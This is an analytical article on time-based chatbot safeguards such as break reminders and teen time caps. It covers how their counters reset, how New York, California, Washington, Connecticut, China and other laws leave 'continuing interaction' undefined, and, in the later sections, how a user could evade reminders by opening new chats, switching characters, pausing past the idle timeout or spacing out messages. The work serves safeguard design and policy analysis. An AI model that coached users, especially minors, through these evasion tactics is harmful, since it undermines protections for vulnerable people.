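# Evading and resetting time-based chatbot safeguards

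## What does a time-based chatbot safeguard count, and when does the count restart?

A time-based chatbot safeguard takes effect when a measured duration or length reaches a set value. Examples include a message that suggests a break after long use, a daily limit for minors, and extra instructions added to a conversation once it has grown long. For each, software compares a running total, the counter, with the set value, and some event resets the counter to zero. A user who triggers that event, on purpose or not, postpones the safeguard. The operator, the company that offers the chatbot, also postpones it by choosing a reset event that happens all the time.

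The most obvious reason for such measures is overuse. OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT to keep users in control of their time, and acknowledged that one of its models had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency (*What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). Lawmakers also worry that people deep in conversation forget they are talking to a machine. New York requires a reminder of this at least every three hours of ongoing conversation, and California has a similar rule for users the operator knows to be minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Another concern is technical, as OpenAI reported that its models' safety training can weaken as a conversation grows long (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025).

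Research on dependence does not closely match what these safeguards count. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days. The heaviest users socialised less by the end and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers randomly assigned voice or text and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes a day, so distress may have led to long use rather than the other way round. The study also measured total use over four weeks. Someone who chats for two hours every evening would accumulate 56 hours, against a required minimum of 140 minutes, but would never trigger a three-hour reminder that restarts each day.

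When the counter reaches its set value, the safeguard can remind the user, block use, or change how the model responds. ChatGPT shows a reminder that reads "is this a good time for a break?" in a pop-up with a button to keep chatting. In October 2025, Character.AI, a service on which people talk with artificial characters, announced a cap of two hours of chat a day for under-18s (Fortune, 2025), and then closed open-ended chat to them altogether. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the standing instructions for its Claude models, stated that the model might forget its instructions over a long conversation, without specifying a length, and that Anthropic might add reminders to the end of the user's message.

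### Five choices

Besides the action, a designer has to choose a unit, a threshold, a reset condition and a counting scope. The unit is what the counter measures, such as minutes in one chat, minutes of use in a day or number of messages. The threshold is the value at which the safeguard takes effect. The reset condition is the event that returns the counter to zero. The counting scope is what the counter belongs to, which may be a chat, an account, a device, a person or several services together.

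Google has published the reset conditions for YouTube's break reminder, which makes it a useful example even though it is not a chatbot safeguard. The timer counts minutes of viewing, and when it reaches a threshold the user has chosen, a reminder appears that the user can dismiss. According to Google's *Take a break reminder*, the timer returns to zero when the user closes the app, signs out, switches devices or pauses a video for more than 30 minutes, and it does not run for offline videos or videos cast from a phone. It therefore covers one signed-in stretch in one app on one device, rather than all viewing on the account. In its announcement, OpenAI promised reminders "during long sessions" but defined neither "long" nor "session".

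A one-hour threshold doesn't specify which time counts, and descriptions of Character.AI's hourly notice differ on this. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) said the notice appeared after an hour-long session on the platform. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* said it appeared after an hour on the platform, and TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* said it appeared after an hour of talking to a chatbot. A teenager who spends twenty minutes with each of three characters has been on the platform for an hour but hasn't talked to any one chatbot for that long. If they took long breaks in between, they haven't had an hour-long session either. The two-hour cap is also ambiguous. Character.AI called it a limit on "chat time", while Australia's online safety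 regulator, eSafety, calls it a limit on "daily use", which could include the time teenagers spend making videos and stories on the site.

### Chat, session and idle timeout

A chat is one conversation thread, with its own history, as the user sees it in the app. A session is a stretch of use that ends after a set period without activity, called the idle timeout. A session may include several chats, and a user may return to the same chat in many sessions over several weeks.

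Software does not always use these terms this way. In *Homebot* (2026), a design for a household assistant, typing the command for a new conversation clears the stored messages but keeps the same session key (the label the program files the conversation under). Speaking the wake word creates a new key every time. A counter tied to the key would therefore keep running after the typed command but restart after the wake word. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of households' web traffic, groups a household's visits to one ChatGPT conversation into a session and starts a new session after a gap of more than an hour, so switching back and forth between two conversations produces two sessions.

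The most common idle timeout is 30 minutes. This is the default in Google Analytics, a service that website owners use to measure visits, according to Google's *About Analytics sessions*. The service sets no limit on how long a session can last. Site owners can raise the timeout to 7 hours and 55 minutes, according to Google's *[GA4] Session*.

*User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) traces the figure to a 1995 paper by Catledge and Pitkow, who found a mean of 9.3 minutes between events in people's browsing and added one and a half standard deviations to get 25.5 minutes. Later researchers rounded this up to 30. The 2014 paper instead plots the gaps between each user's actions on a logarithmic scale. In most of its data, the gaps form two humps, one of short pauses within a stretch of use and one of long absences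 between stretches, with a valley at around an hour. The paper sets the timeout where a gap is equally likely to belong to either hump, and recommends one hour as a rule of thumb. None of the seven systems it studied was a chatbot, and the fitted timeouts for single activities ranged from 14 minutes, for games of League of Legends, to 335 minutes, for questions on the programming site Stack Overflow.

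Chatbot researchers tend to pick a timeout and check whether their results hold under another. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) calls the single threshold "a modeling choice" and gives results at 15, 30 and 60 minutes; some of its categories of use hold steady and others shift. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment, found that a more relational persona lengthened users' total session time by 11.4 percent under a 60-minute timeout and 10.7 percent under a 90-minute one. The choice of timeout made little difference to that average over many users. But a safeguard acts on one person at one moment, and under a 30-minute timeout, whether that person gets a reminder can depend on whether they paused for 29 minutes or 31.

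### The rule, with five messages

Take one counting scope, for instance one account, and let $t_1, t_2, \dots$ be the times of successive messages from the user. Write $C$ for the counter, $g$ for the idle timeout and $T$ for the threshold. The counter starts at $C_1 = 0$, and each later message updates it:

$$C_i = \begin{cases} C_{i-1} + (t_i - t_{i-1}) & \text{if } t_i - t_{i-1} \le g \\ 0 & \text{if } t_i - t_{i-1} > g \end{cases}$$

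The safeguard acts at the first message for which $C_i \ge T$. For a notice that recurs every three hours, the software must either reset $C$ to zero after each notice or act again at $2T$, $3T$ and so on.

Suppose $T$ is 180 minutes and a user sends five messages in one evening, opening a new chat for the fourth. The times are invented, and the gaps are wider than in a lively chat so that five messages are enough for the example. The last three columns show the counter in minutes under three designs, all of which an operator could describe as "three hours".

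| Message | Time | Gap (min) | Per account, g = 60 | Per account, g = 30 | Per chat, g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:00 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 (first chat) |
| 2 | 18:50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 (first chat) |
| 3 | 19:45 | 55 | 105 | 0 | 105 (first chat) |
| 4 | 20:40 | 55 | 160 | 0 | 0 (second chat) |
| 5 | 21:05 | 25 | 185 | 25 | 25 (second chat) |

Only the first design triggers, at 21:05. Shortening the idle timeout to 30 minutes leaves the counter at 25 minutes. With a one-hour timeout but a separate count for each chat, the counter reaches at most 105 minutes.

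The reset condition, the unit and the action matter as much. If the count resets at midnight instead of after a pause, and the same evening begins at 22:00, the 185 minutes split into 120 before midnight and 65 after it. If the unit is messages, the total is five, which a fast typist reaches in a couple of minutes. Phang and his co-authors measured duration rather than messages because people exchange messages at different rates in voice and in text. The user at 21:05 may get a pop-up they can dismiss, a locked screen or a model with different instructions. Some reminders are harder to ignore than others. Axios reported that in 2024 Character.AI was planning to stop teenagers from dismissing its hourly notice.

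A weakness of the rule is that $g$ determines both which gaps count as use and which gaps reset the total. Suppose someone chats steadily for two hours, spends 40 minutes on dinner and then chats for another hour and a half. If $g$ is 30 minutes, dinner resets the counter, which ends at 90 minutes. If $g$ is 60 minutes, dinner counts as use and the counter ends at 250 minutes. Counting only active time, which excludes pauses longer than a set length $p$, avoids both results. A pause between $p$ and $g$ then stops the clock without resetting it. With $p$ at 30 minutes and $g$ at 60, the counter ends at 210 minutes, which is how long the person actually chatted.

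### Evasion, incidental reset and narrow definition

A count can fall short of its threshold for reasons that call for different responses. Deliberate evasion occurs when a user restarts or avoids the count to get past the safeguard. An incidental reset is a restart that the user did not intend as evasion, such as opening a new chat for a new subject. A narrow definition is one in which the operator has chosen a unit, reset condition or scope under which ordinary use seldom reaches the threshold.

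A timer can reset without the user knowing. Ctrl.blog's *Don't trust YouTube's break-reminders*, a personal blog post, points out that phones automatically close background apps to save battery and memory, so a quick switch to a messaging app and back may restart YouTube's timer. This was not measured, but it follows directly from the reset conditions Google lists.

A counter's input doesn't show whether someone reset it to evade the safeguard. The software has only the times of messages, an identifier for the chat or account, and perhaps a record that the app closed. If two people each open a new chat at 20:40, one to avoid a reminder that is about to appear and the other to ask for a recipe, they leave the same record. An operator with the records of many users might find that restarts cluster just before the threshold. This would suggest that some people were avoiding the reminder, but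 it wouldn't show which ones. Penalising new chats would therefore also penalise people who opened them for other reasons. Counting by account removes the need to know the motive in this case, because opening a new chat doesn't change the total.

The user in the table's last column did nothing unusual, but the three-hour safeguard had no chance of firing that evening because of how narrowly it defines what counts. Whether a definition is too narrow depends on what the safeguard is for. Counting per chat suits a measure like Anthropic's, which addresses what happens to a model over one long conversation, but it works poorly for a break reminder, which is meant to address how a person spends the evening, however many chats that takes. Operators can connect chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry over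 from one chat to later ones in rare, high-risk cases. A running total of minutes would be much simpler to carry over.

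## What do the laws count, and what do they leave undefined?

The laws that require timed reminders in companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, all set the threshold $T$ in the formula above. It is three hours in New York, California and Oregon, three for adults and one for minors in Washington and Connecticut, and two in China. The laws do much less to define the idle timeout or the counting scope, so an operator still has to decide whether a new chat or a dinner break resets the count. Most of the guidance comes from a few words such as "continuing", "continuous" and "interaction", which lawmakers did not use consistently.

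### New York's "continuing" interactions

New York's rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires an operator to tell users, verbally or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the beginning of any interaction with an AI companion, although it "need not exceed once per day", and then "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions".

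Days before the rule took effect in November 2025, the law firm Davis Polk pointed out in *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025) that the law does not specify how to tell when one interaction ends and another begins, although the three-hour periods depend on this.

Suppose each chat is a separate interaction. Someone starts chatting at 08:00, opens a new chat every 2 hours and 50 minutes (at 10:50, 13:40, 16:30 and 19:20), and stops at 22:10. They get a notice at 08:00. The operator doesn't have to repeat it when the later chats start, because once a day is enough, and no chat reaches the three hours that would require another notice. The user sees one notice in more than 14 hours. If the whole day is one continuing interaction, further notices are due at 11:00, 14:00, 17:00 and 20:00. The sentence can be read as treating each chat as an interaction, but the law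 on this isn't settled.

The once-a-day clause matters as much as the undefined word. Without it, the same user would see five notices, one at the start of each chat, as many as under the broader reading. The clause keeps people who open the app a dozen times a day for a minute each from seeing a notice every time, but it also lets users postpone the next notice by restarting, without triggering a new one.

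An operator could defend the narrow reading by pointing to that clause, since a limit of one opening notice per day would be pointless unless a user could begin several interactions in a day. That is a fair argument, but it doesn't show that a new chat begins a new interaction. One could equally begin after a long pause. The sentence never mentions chats or threads, and someone who closes one window and opens another with the same companion ten seconds later has, in ordinary English, carried on talking to it. The purpose of the notice also favours the broader reading, because an empty chat window is unlikely to remind someone who has forgotten they are talking to a machine.

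### California and Oregon

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, has a similar phrase but covers fewer people. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must provide a notification "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions". The notification must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The operator must also disclose to minors that they are interacting with AI, but the act sets no time for that disclosure. If each chat counts separately, a teenager who opens a new one every 2 hours and 50 minutes gets no break reminder.

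The act defines seven terms, but not "interaction" or "continuing". Its definition of a companion chatbot includes the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", so an interaction must be shorter than a relationship, but it could be a single exchange of messages, a chat or an evening. The act also distinguishes a companion chatbot from the platform that hosts it, and ties the reminder to the chatbot. A teenager who moves between three characters on one platform may be having one continuing interaction or three, depending on whether each character is a separate companion chatbot.

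California requires operators to provide the reminder "by default". The phrase could allow a setting that turns the reminder off, and a teenager wouldn't then need to restart the count. The act doesn't specify whether the user, a parent or nobody may change the default.

Oregon enacted its law on 31 March 2026, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires much the same message for minors, but leaves out the word "continuing". The reminder is due "at a minimum of every three hours of interaction".

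This can be read as a running total. An employer who promises a day off for every hundred hours of work doesn't expect the employee to work them without a break. The operator would then add up a minor's time across chats and days. A minor who chats for two hours every evening would reach three hours midway through the second evening and six at the end of the third, and would get 18 reminders in four weeks.

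The second evening also gives a reason to doubt this reading, because the reminder would arrive after only an hour of chatting. Telling someone to take a break makes more sense after a long stretch than at an arbitrary point in a lifetime total. An operator could argue that "every three hours" describes a clock that runs while an interaction lasts, and the act doesn't settle this. Its wording does suggest that time with different characters on one platform should be counted together, since the user should take a break from interactions with the companion "or artificial intelligence companion platform". Elsewhere the act refers to "prior interactions or user sessions" without defining either term.

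### Washington's deleted trigger

Washington's legislators considered a rule under which restarting a chat would have triggered a notice. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025) listed three occasions when an operator had to disclose that the chatbot was not human: at the beginning of the interaction, at least every three hours during "continued interaction", and "whenever the user engages in a new session". The next version, Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), kept all three and shortened the interval for minors to one hour.

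Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which incorporates floor amendments, has no new-session trigger for adults or minors. The engrossed substitute for the related Senate Bill 5984 doesn't list one either. Governor Bob Ferguson signed the House bill on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Two other law firms' summaries of the signed act match the engrossed text. Mayer Brown (2026) lists the triggers as the beginning of an interaction and every three hours during continued interactions, and Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* adds the hourly interval for under-18s.

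If every new session also begins a new interaction, deleting the new-session trigger changes nothing. Otherwise, the deletion affects people who keep a single chat going for months. Suppose someone returns to the same chat for two hours every evening. An operator could argue that the interaction began only once, when the user first opened the chat, and that no evening reaches three hours, so no further notice is due. Under the earlier drafts, each evening would have been a new session with its own notice.

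In court, an operator could cite the drafting history to argue that legislators considered and rejected a notice for every session, while a user could answer that they only removed a repetition. The three bill texts contain no explanation of the change.

Washington did not copy New York's once-a-day clause, so the New York restart is much less useful there. If each new chat counts as a new interaction, it restarts the three-hour count but also requires an opening notice. To avoid both the opening and three-hour notices, an operator would have to count a months-long chat as one interaction for the first and as many interactions for the second.

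The engrossed text also applies its three-hour rule for all users during "continued interaction" but its one-hour rule for minors during "continuous interaction". A conversation that resumes after lunch has continued, but it is hard to call it continuous. Someone could therefore argue that a short pause prevents the hourly notice for minors but not the three-hour notice for everyone. The original bill weakens this argument. It used both words even though both intervals were then three hours, so the difference looks like a drafting accident.

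### The option of a notice that stays on screen

Connecticut's SB 5 lets operators of companion chatbots comply with its notice requirement without timing interactions or deciding when they end. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the governor signed the bill on 27 May 2026, and its companion provisions take effect in January 2027. Where a reasonable person could take the companion for a human, the operator may show a static written notice throughout every interaction. Or it may give a notice at the start of the first interaction in any 24-hour period, and then hourly for under-18s or every three hours for adults during continuous interaction. An operator that chooses the timed notices needs a rule for what interrupts a continuous interaction and for when the 24 hours begin.

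The same act uses a daily total for social media. Morrison Foerster reports that from January 2028, the default settings on minors' accounts must limit access to algorithmic feeds to one hour per day. Closing and reopening the app wouldn't give a teenager another hour. For companions, Connecticut's legislators chose to count continuous interaction instead.

Georgia has the same hourly and three-hourly intervals as Connecticut and Washington, according to Morrison Foerster. Summaries like this are useful for finding the intervals but can leave out the words a restart depends on. The firm says New York's opening notice is due at the beginning of any interaction, without mentioning that once a day is enough. Davis Polk also leaves this out, in the same note where it identified the missing definition.

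As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) required disclosure to any user the operator knows to be a minor, through a persistent visible disclaimer, a notice at the beginning of each interaction and every three hours in a continuous one, or an answer when the user asks whether the service is human. Because "or" joins the options, an operator could read the bill as letting it choose the last and show nothing to a child who never asks.

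For users in general, the introduced bill joined its requirements with "and", so where a reasonable person would be misled, the operator had to give the notice at the first interaction of each day, at least every three hours in a continuous interaction, and in reply to users who ask. An adult could have received more notices than a child, which may well have been unintended. The bill's printed summary carries a warning that it doesn't reflect later amendments.

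### China's two-hour rule

China's Interim Measures for AI services that imitate human interaction have been in force since 15 July 2026. Commentators disagree about who must get the two-hour reminder. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the American law firm Latham & Watkins, lists it among the steps a provider must take when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) treats it as a duty towards every user, separate from the warning about dependence.

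The text supports the broader reading. In シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full measures, the relevant paragraph of Article 18 has two sentences. The first requires a provider that finds a user tending towards excessive dependence or addiction to remind them prominently that the content comes from an AI. The second doesn't refer to dependence. It requires the provider to remind a user, in the dialogue or by a pop-up, to watch how long they are using the service each time their continuous use exceeds two hours.

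Chinese media describe the rule in the same way. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), an article from the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, gives the condition as "连续使用服务每超过2小时" (each time continuous use of the service exceeds two hours), without mentioning dependence. *China issues rules to address emotional dependency on AI companion bots* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), a report carried by the state news service ECNS, also lists the reminder and the dependence pop-up as separate duties. Latham & Watkins probably linked the reminder to dependence because the two sentences are in the same paragraph of the rule. Under the firm's reading, a user could chat for nine hours without a reminder as long as the provider noticed no sign of dependence.

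The Chinese rule counts use of "the service", while the American ones count "interactions". A new chat in the same app is still use of the same service, so this wording gives little support for the New York restart. But the rule doesn't define "continuous". Article 19 requires a provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, by voice or by typing a keyword. Leaving would be an obvious point to end the count, but the measures don't connect it to Article 18. It is therefore unclear whether the count restarts for a user who leaves at 1 hour 55 minutes and returns a minute later.

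A purposive reading has some support here too. Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, told 钟 that reality reminders and time limits in substance oblige platforms to take due care throughout, as the risk accumulates. Resetting the count after a one-minute break would fit badly with that duty. His view is an academic's and doesn't bind a regulator.

For minors, Article 14 requires a special mode with options that include regular reality reminders and limits on time of use, but it does not specify a number of minutes or a reset condition. 钟 tried several companion apps after the rules took effect and found that some bar minors from logging in between 22:00 and 06:00. This ban depends only on the time of day, so users have no running total to reset. Providers will still need some measure of use, because the safety assessments they file under Article 23 must cover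 time of use.

### The same day under each rule

The table applies the other rules to the New York example, in which a user chats from 08:00 to 22:10 without a pause and opens a new chat every 2 hours and 50 minutes, for five chats in all. It gives the number of timed notices due if each chat counts separately and if the whole day counts as one. It assumes that the rule covers the chatbot, that the operator knows a minor's age, and that operators in Connecticut choose timed notices over the static one. Both columns are interpretations of the rules' wording, and no operator has published counts like these.

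| Rule | User | Each chat counted separately | Whole day counted as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Anyone | 1 | 5 |
| California | Minor | 0 | 4 |
| Oregon | Minor | 0 | 4 |
| Washington | Adult | 5 | 5 |
| Washington | Minor | 15 | 15 |
| Connecticut | Adult | 1 | 5 |
| Connecticut | Minor | 11 | 15 |
| Colorado, as introduced | Adult | 1 | 5 |
| China | Anyone | 5 | 7 |

The number of notices in Washington doesn't change, because each restart postpones one notice but triggers an opening notice in its place. New York, Connecticut and the Colorado bill require only one opening notice a day, so restarting can eliminate up to four notices. California and Oregon have no timed opening notice, so the number there can fall to zero.

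Restarting chats removes a smaller share of notices when the interval is short. Under Connecticut's hourly rule, a minor still gets two notices within each chat, and the narrow reading removes only 4 of 15. To avoid hourly notices altogether, a user would have to open a new chat at least once an hour, which takes more effort and is harder to do by accident. The result is similar under China's two-hour interval, where restarts remove 2 of 7 notices.

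### Whose time counts

Some reminders depend on what the operator knows about the user's age. California's applies only if the operator knows that the user is a minor. Oregon's law also covers cases in which the operator "has reason to believe" so, which might include a user who keeps mentioning their ninth-grade homework. In Washington, a 15-year-old who registers as an adult would still get the three-hour notice, but would get the hourly one only if the operator knows their age or the chatbot is directed to minors.

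The first substitute version of Washington's bill defined "knowing" to cover any age the user gave in a chat that the operator could access, and any age the operator assigned to the user for marketing. The engrossed version leaves the word undefined, so it is less certain what effect a teenager's mention of their age in a chat would have.

The laws also apply only to certain chatbots. Oregon's law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by doing all three of these things: remembering past interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. California's covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, a test that a general assistant could meet more easily. Idaho and Iowa regulate "conversational AI services" without requiring a sustained relationship, according to Morrison Foerster.

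China's measures apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction and exclude study aids and work assistants. Many apps offer both. If a student spends an hour and a half on algebra and then an hour talking about a break-up in the same app, the measures don't make clear whether the algebra counts towards the two hours. Just Security reports that the companies behind the large Chinese assistants Doubao and Qwen avoided much of this problem by shutting down user-built personas around the day the rules took effect, but kept the general assistants running.

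A bipartisan US Senate bill of 28 October 2025 would ban minors from AI companions, according to Davis Polk. Because the ban would depend on the user's age, it would not need to define a continuing interaction. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they evaluate and limit the risks of companion chatbots, especially for children and teenagers. Nearly a year later, according to Just Security, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

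## How can a user restart or slow the count within one account?

A user who stays logged in to one account can keep a counter below its threshold by opening a new chat, switching to another character, pausing for longer than the idle timeout, or writing so slowly that the software doesn't count the time between messages. Each method works only if the safeguard is designed in certain ways, and the effort ranges from one tap to hours of slow conversation.

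### New chats and other characters

Opening a new chat restarts the count if the count covers only a single chat. The main drawback is that the new chat may lack the context of the earlier discussion, apart from whatever a memory feature carries over, though users can carry some of it over themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of them had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into several conversations. The paper doesn't connect this to a timer, but it shows that someone attached to a particular persona can greatly reduce what they lose by starting a new chat.

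A user may be able to reset the count without giving up the old chat. Suppose the software shows a reminder after three hours, counts time separately for each chat, and clears a chat's count after 30 idle minutes. The user talks in one chat for 2 hours and 50 minutes, spends 31 minutes in a second chat, and returns to the first, where the count is back at zero. They have talked without a pause and kept the first chat's context. If the first chat's count didn't expire, it would resume at 170 minutes and trigger a reminder ten minutes later.

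Switching characters works the same way if each character has its own counter. This is no inconvenience to a user who likes variety, but someone who wants to talk to only one character has to spend half an hour with another.

People also leave and return like this without trying to evade anything. In the American desktop records used in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, households that switched to another ChatGPT conversation and later reopened the first did so after a median gap of about 82 minutes. If a safeguard kept a separate count for each chat and reset it after an hour away, more than half of those returns would start from zero.

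### Pausing for longer than the timeout

If the counter covers the whole account, a new chat doesn't help, but a pause does as long as there is an idle timeout. The user talks for just under $T$, stays away for just over $g$, and starts again from zero. Someone who keeps this up never gets a reminder, and the share of their time that they can spend talking approaches

$$\frac{T}{T+g}$$

With a three-hour threshold and a 30-minute timeout, the share is 180/210, or 86 percent. With a five-minute timeout, it is 180/185, or 97 percent, so a shorter timeout makes evasion easier. The table gives the share for the one-, two- and three-hour intervals in the companion chatbot laws, which let the operator set the timeout.

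| Idle timeout | One-hour threshold | Two-hour threshold | Three-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 96% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% | 86% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 67% | 75% |

If the chatbot shows a reminder after three hours and a 30-minute pause resets the count, a user awake for 16 hours could chat for 14 of them without a reminder by taking four pauses. If a five-minute pause were enough, they could chat for 15 hours and 35 minutes.

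A user who stops for half an hour to reset the count has taken the break that a reminder would have suggested, so with a long timeout this tactic is close to compliance. But if the timeout is only five minutes, a trip to the kitchen is enough to reset the count.

An operator that counts active time can set a much longer timeout, because a long break for dinner adds nothing to the total. With a timeout of eight hours, roughly a night's sleep, the share in the formula falls to 27 percent.

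The desktop records contain 263,008 conversations, which the researchers divided into 409,133 sessions using a one-hour timeout. Households therefore returned to a conversation after more than an hour about 146,000 times, and each return would reset a per-chat counter with that timeout. A 30-minute timeout would produce about 166,000 resets, 14 percent more, and a 15-minute timeout about 186,000. The figures don't include how many of those counters were close to three hours, so they can't be used to estimate how many reminders the resets would have prevented.

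### Spacing out messages

If the software counts only active time, a user can also keep the count from rising by spacing out messages. For example, if it leaves out gaps longer than five minutes, a user could send a message every six minutes for five hours, 51 messages in all, and the count would stay at zero without a reset.

Waiting six minutes before each reply limits the user to about ten messages an hour. Someone in the middle of an emotional exchange probably won't wait that long. But a student who works through a problem between questions, or a writer who drafts long passages of a story, may leave such gaps without thinking about a timer. If half their time falls in gaps longer than five minutes, six hours of use count as three.

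*Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) found that the vast majority of pauses between messages in the same conversation were short, although some lasted several days. Most users would therefore probably have to change their habits to space out their messages.

The tactic relies on a sharp cutoff, where a five-minute gap adds five minutes to the total and a six-minute gap adds nothing. If the software counted each longer gap as five minutes, the same exchange would total 250 minutes. Counting all the time the app is open would also defeat the tactic, but it would include time when the user had walked away. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Break Timers Keep Interrupting Chats* relays complaints about this from users who opened the app briefly, stepped away, and came back to find that the timer had apparently counted a full session. RoboRhythms is a commercial blog that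 promotes rival apps, and it reports no test of the timer, so this is weak evidence about how Character.AI counts.

### What a daily total stops

A daily total for the whole account defeats three of the four tactics. If a user talks for five hours in a day, the total still comes to five hours even if they start new chats, switch characters, or pause every few hours. Spacing out messages still works if the total excludes the longer gaps between them.

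A user can also combine two days' allowances if the total resets at midnight. Under a two-hour daily limit, someone who starts at 22:00 can chat for four hours without a pause, until 02:00. They then have no time left for the rest of the second day.

Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes an optional reminder that appears once a user's daily time with Claude reaches a limit they choose. The setting applies on the web, the desktop app and the mobile app. Starting a new chat or taking a short break shouldn't affect the day's running total. The help page doesn't specify which gaps between messages count as time with Claude, so it's unclear whether spacing messages out would. The user has little need for these tactics, because they can snooze or dismiss the reminder and carry on.

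### How long are chats, and how do heavy users spread them?

Most chats are too short to reach a threshold measured in hours. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counted the exchanges per conversation in two research collections, ShareChat and WildChat. In ShareChat, the median was three for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and one for Perplexity, an AI search service. In WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations, it was two. Three messages from a user have two gaps between them, so they could span three hours only if the gaps averaged 90 minutes. A timeout of 30 or 60 minutes would then have reset the count.

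In ShareChat, conversations average 7.5 exchanges for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Gemini. These averages are higher than the medians because a minority of conversations run much longer. Length also varies somewhat by subject. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), another analysis of WildChat, conversations about relationships and personal reflection averaged 2.96 turns, tutoring and health advice averaged 3.13, and greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05. All of these averages are too low to suggest conversations that last an evening.

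Some users of companion apps, however, keep a single conversation going for a very long time, which makes a per-chat counter more likely to reach its threshold. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed 47 conversations that users of the companion app Replika had donated to researchers. The median length was 30 turns, but the mean was 564 because a few very long conversations contained most of the messages. The donors chose what to share, so these may not be typical Replika chats.

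Other heavy users divide their time among hundreds of chats. The 19 people studied by Moore and colleagues exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 chats, and the median chat had 14 messages. The heaviest user exchanged 121,415 of those messages in 984 chats over 583 days, or about 208 a day, counting both sides. That user's longest chat had 1,418 messages, about 1 percent of their total. A per-chat counter might well have reached three hours in that chat, but it would have missed most of this person's use.

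Others in the same group had a different pattern. One user's longest chat had 5,067 messages, and five participants supplied only one chat each, so it is unclear from the logs whether they had others. All 19 were in the study because of apparent harm, and their habits may not match those of heavy users in general. Their use of many chats also doesn't suggest that they were avoiding break reminders, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in August 2025. More than half of the heaviest user's 583 days fell before then.

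### How often do people evade a reminder on purpose?

Nobody appears to have published data on how often users restart or slow a count to avoid a break reminder. The nearest figures come from OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, released on 7 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, fewer than 2 percent of teenagers chat for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

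OpenAI presented the second figure as a sign that its measures were working, but a teenager who ended the chat and immediately opened another would count as a success. Some conversations would also have ended in those five minutes without a reminder, and there is no comparison group to show how many. In the other half or so of conversations, the user kept going.

The 2 percent figure depends on what "straight" means. If OpenAI measured each chat separately, a teenager who chatted for five hours across three chats might not be counted. The daily average of under 15 minutes is also a poor guide to heavy use, because if 2 percent of teenagers chatted for three hours on a given day, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the average.

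Some operators may not have had the records they needed to look for evasion. Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, said in Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard* that the company had no internal system for measuring time spent on Claude when it began work on its usage dashboard.

### Why a dismissible reminder gives little reason to evade it

Even without a measurement, there is good reason to expect deliberate evasion of break reminders to be rare. Opening a new chat takes at least as much effort as tapping through ChatGPT's pop-up and may lose context, and pausing means waiting half an hour under a 30-minute timeout. To prevent the pop-up, the user would also have to track the time and act before the threshold. Once it has appeared, restarting the chat has no advantage over dismissing it if both reset the counter.

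Someone might still dislike the interruption enough to avoid it, for instance if it breaks the illusion of a role-play. But they would have to dislike it a lot to keep track of the time for three hours when doing so saves only one tap.

A user can't dismiss a hard limit, so even an awkward workaround may seem worth trying. A teenager who wants a third hour under a two-hour cap has to evade the limit or wait until the next day. *Shorten or remove the 24-hour break time limit on Character.AI*, a user petition, complains of a lockout lasting a full day. If a 31-minute pause could prevent a lockout that long, it would save the user more than 23 hours of waiting.

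Another petition, *Remove or Extend the Time Limit on Chatting in Character AI*, complains that the limit interrupts conversations too quickly and asks for a way to turn it off. Both petitions show that some users resent hard limits, but not how many tried to get around one. People who petition to change a rule may be obeying it in the meantime.

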